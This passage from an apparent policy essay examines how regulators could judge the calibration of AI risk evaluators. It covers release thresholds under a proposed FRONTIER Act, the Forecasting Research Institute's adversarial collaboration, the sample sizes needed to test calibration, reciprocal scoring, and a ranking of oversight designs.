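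The Department of Commerce could fix much of this through regulations. The bill already defines a catastrophe fairly precisely, as an incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also lets the department require additional material in evaluators' reports. The department could therefore ask for the probability of such an incident within a year, and publish guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

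Someone still has to set the threshold for blocking a release. Politicians dislike doing this, and a developer that sets its own threshold has an interest in a high one. Evaluators who know the threshold may also adjust their estimates to get the decision they want. If the threshold is 1%, an evaluator who believes the risk is 0.8% can block a release by writing 1.2%, which worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.000016. The regulator could reduce this temptation by setting several thresholds, so that a slightly higher estimate leads to closer monitoring or a limited release instead of a ban. The case for separating the estimate from the choice of threshold comes from intelligence research and decision theory, not from trials with AI evaluators.

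### Bringing opposing camps together

Evaluators who distrust each other's motives can agree on a test before either side knows the result. Daniel Kahneman developed this approach, called adversarial collaboration, for scientific disputes, and Tetlock and Mellers proposed using it in intelligence. For example, some analysts might think that China is preparing to expand, and others that its aims are defensive. Each group would predict how the Chinese navy will behave over the next few years. If the navy acted more aggressively than the second group expected, that group would have to lower its confidence by an agreed amount, perhaps from 90% to 75%. Tetlock and Mellers admit that the method may not work as well in political disputes as in scientific ones.

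Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describe a direct trial on AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. They read background material, held discussions, and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. The views of the two groups moved only slightly:

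| Median estimate that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR would discover dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of danger would. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations. Evaluators' findings can therefore influence both groups,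 but most of the disagreement was about later events. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups also understood each other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations also report mixed results. In a survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed and 24% said that they had not. Another 41% gave more complicated answers, often saying that both sides had refined their theories.

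But people can become better calibrated without agreeing. The 2023 project produced predictions from both camps, and events will settle most of them by 2030. It also suggested that opponents may be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

A narrower dispute might suit evaluators better. In August 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have doubled the pace of the company's research, and Anthropic thought they had not. The two organisations could agree on how to measure the speed-up, register separate predictions, and have a third party measure it. This would take a lot of time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the 2023 project.

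### How many cases does it take?

A register reveals little about calibration until it contains enough settled cases. Suppose that one evaluator's "5%" risks really do occur 5% of the time, while another's occur 15% of the time. An overseer wants a test that wrongly accuses the accurate evaluator only 5% of the time and catches the other 80% of the time. The approximate number of independent cases needed is

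*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ is the true frequency. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the overseer's requirements. With *p*₀ at 0.05 and *p*₁ at 0.15, the formula gives 43.4, so the overseer needs about 44 cases.

Over 44 cases, the accurate evaluator should see about two of the risks occur, and the other evaluator should see six or seven. Because the number of risks that occur is always a whole number, no rule meets the requirements exactly. An overseer who investigates when five or more occur will wrongly suspect the accurate evaluator about 7% of the time and catch the other evaluator 81% of the time.

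Overwarning takes far longer to detect. If an evaluator says 5% for risks that occur only 1.7% of the time, the estimate is three times too high, just as the other evaluator's was three times too low. Yet the same test needs about 196 cases to detect the error. Even if 5% were correct, only two events would be expected in 44 cases, so seeing one or none is weak evidence of overwarning. A scoring scheme with a short record will therefore catch evaluators who are too relaxed much sooner than those who are too alarmed. It could even encourage overwarning if evaluators realise they are unlikely to be caught.

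Rarer dangers also require longer records to check an evaluator's calibration. It takes about 236 cases to tell whether the risks an evaluator rates at 1% occur 1% or 3% of the time.

The cases must also be independent, and claims about the same model seldom are. An evaluator who misunderstands how to bring out a model's abilities may be wrong about all of them at once. If an evaluator makes *m* claims about each model and their outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the number of claims is worth only

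number of claims ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With 11 claims about each of four models and a correlation of 0.3, 44 claims are worth only 11 independent ones.

Few AI evaluators will have 44 independent cases at one probability level. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who worked for one developer and made one estimate at that level in each six-monthly report would need 22 years to collect them. The bill would require evaluators to keep their reports and supporting material for only five years. A regulator checking calibration would need to keep the predictions and outcomes for much longer.

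Overseers can learn more from a short track record by scoring forecasts at all levels of probability and combining related evaluators' results. According to Telling the Future, a newsletter by a former Good Judgment Project participant, it takes about 100 different questions to separate reliably good forecasters from lucky ones. An evaluation team could reach that number within a few years if it made many narrow predictions about many models. But combined results measure only the group's calibration, and one overcautious member's errors could cancel out those of a member who is too relaxed.

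### Scoring claims that no event will settle

Collecting more cases will not settle a claim about extinction by 2100 in time to judge the evaluator who made it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on such claims by how well they predict the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. Organisers divide experienced forecasters into two separate teams, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, they can usually predict its median best by working out the truth.

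The method can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they could also all skip the research and say zero, and then nobody would gain by changing their answer. Participants lose this incentive to be lazy if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the research and expects others who do it to reach the same answer.

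The first of two studies tested the method on questions with answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people predicted figures for the end of the month on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly told some of them that the most accurate would win prizes. Others could win by being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had no incentive to be accurate. In this table, lower scores are better:

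| Incentive | Median error score, main measure | Median error score, including how uncertain people said they were |
|---|---|---|
| Match the true outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Match the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure and slightly worse on the other. But participants were trying to match the forecasts of superforecasters whom organisers had chosen for their past accuracy on similar questions. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

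The second study shows that two groups that read the same evidence and make the same assumptions can agree closely and both be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policy options would save from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but their estimates for 2020 ranked the options in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual tolls were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The rankings may still have been sound, since later research supported some of them.

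Fear of blame could produce the same kind of agreement. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care both about the truth and about winning the prize. In their model, a forecaster's best answer is

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected answer of the other team) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *b* is how much the prize matters. An evaluator who believes 2%, expects frightened colleagues to say 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth will report 8%. If everyone expects inflated estimates, the score rewards inflation. In a survey after the second study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied said that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were usually small.

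Confidential information causes a further problem. An evaluator who has seen a developer's private incident reports may know that a model is more dangerous than it looks, but if the other team has not seen the reports, the evaluator gets a better score by ignoring them. Karger and colleagues suggest making teams large enough for useful information to spread. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A larger team does not help when the developer has shown the information to only a few people under a promise of secrecy.

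The choice of the other team also matters for AI risk. In the 2023 project, an evaluator trying to match the sceptics should have said 0.12%, and one trying to match the concerned group should have said 20%, over 160 times as much. Whoever selected the other team would largely decide which evaluators looked accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Overseers could use it to reward careful work on long-range questions, but a good score would not be evidence that a risk rating was right.

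### Ranking the designs

The following order gives most weight to what evaluators could do now, and then to the evidence behind each design:

| Design | Use in AI by late 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside review of reasoning | METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports | Direct evidence that reviewers find faults, but not that evaluators become more accurate |
| 2. Dated register of predictions | Forecasting projects have recorded predictions about evaluators' findings | Extrapolated from intelligence research and forecasting tournaments |
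| 3. Random retesting of all-clears and warnings | The FRONTIER Act would allow repeat assessments but does not require random selection | Sampling arithmetic, and extrapolation from proposals for intelligence |
| 4. Separate probabilities and thresholds | The FRONTIER Act would do this for emergency orders | Extrapolated from proposals for intelligence, with support from decision theory |
| 5. Joint work by opposing camps | The Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project | A direct trial, in which views hardly converged |

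Outside review would work well with a register of predictions. Reviewers could check before the tests whether the reasoning supported the predicted numbers, then check the results later. Neither design would need a new law, but developers would have to give reviewers continued access.

Retesting could become more useful than either, because it can show that an all-clear or a warning was wrong, not just badly argued. It ranks lower because it needs a second skilled team with access to the same model, and developers have little reason to pay for one voluntarily. A licensing law with compulsory random checks would solve this incentive problem. The fourth design is cheap once a regulator has chosen a threshold, but evaluators cannot choose it for the regulator.
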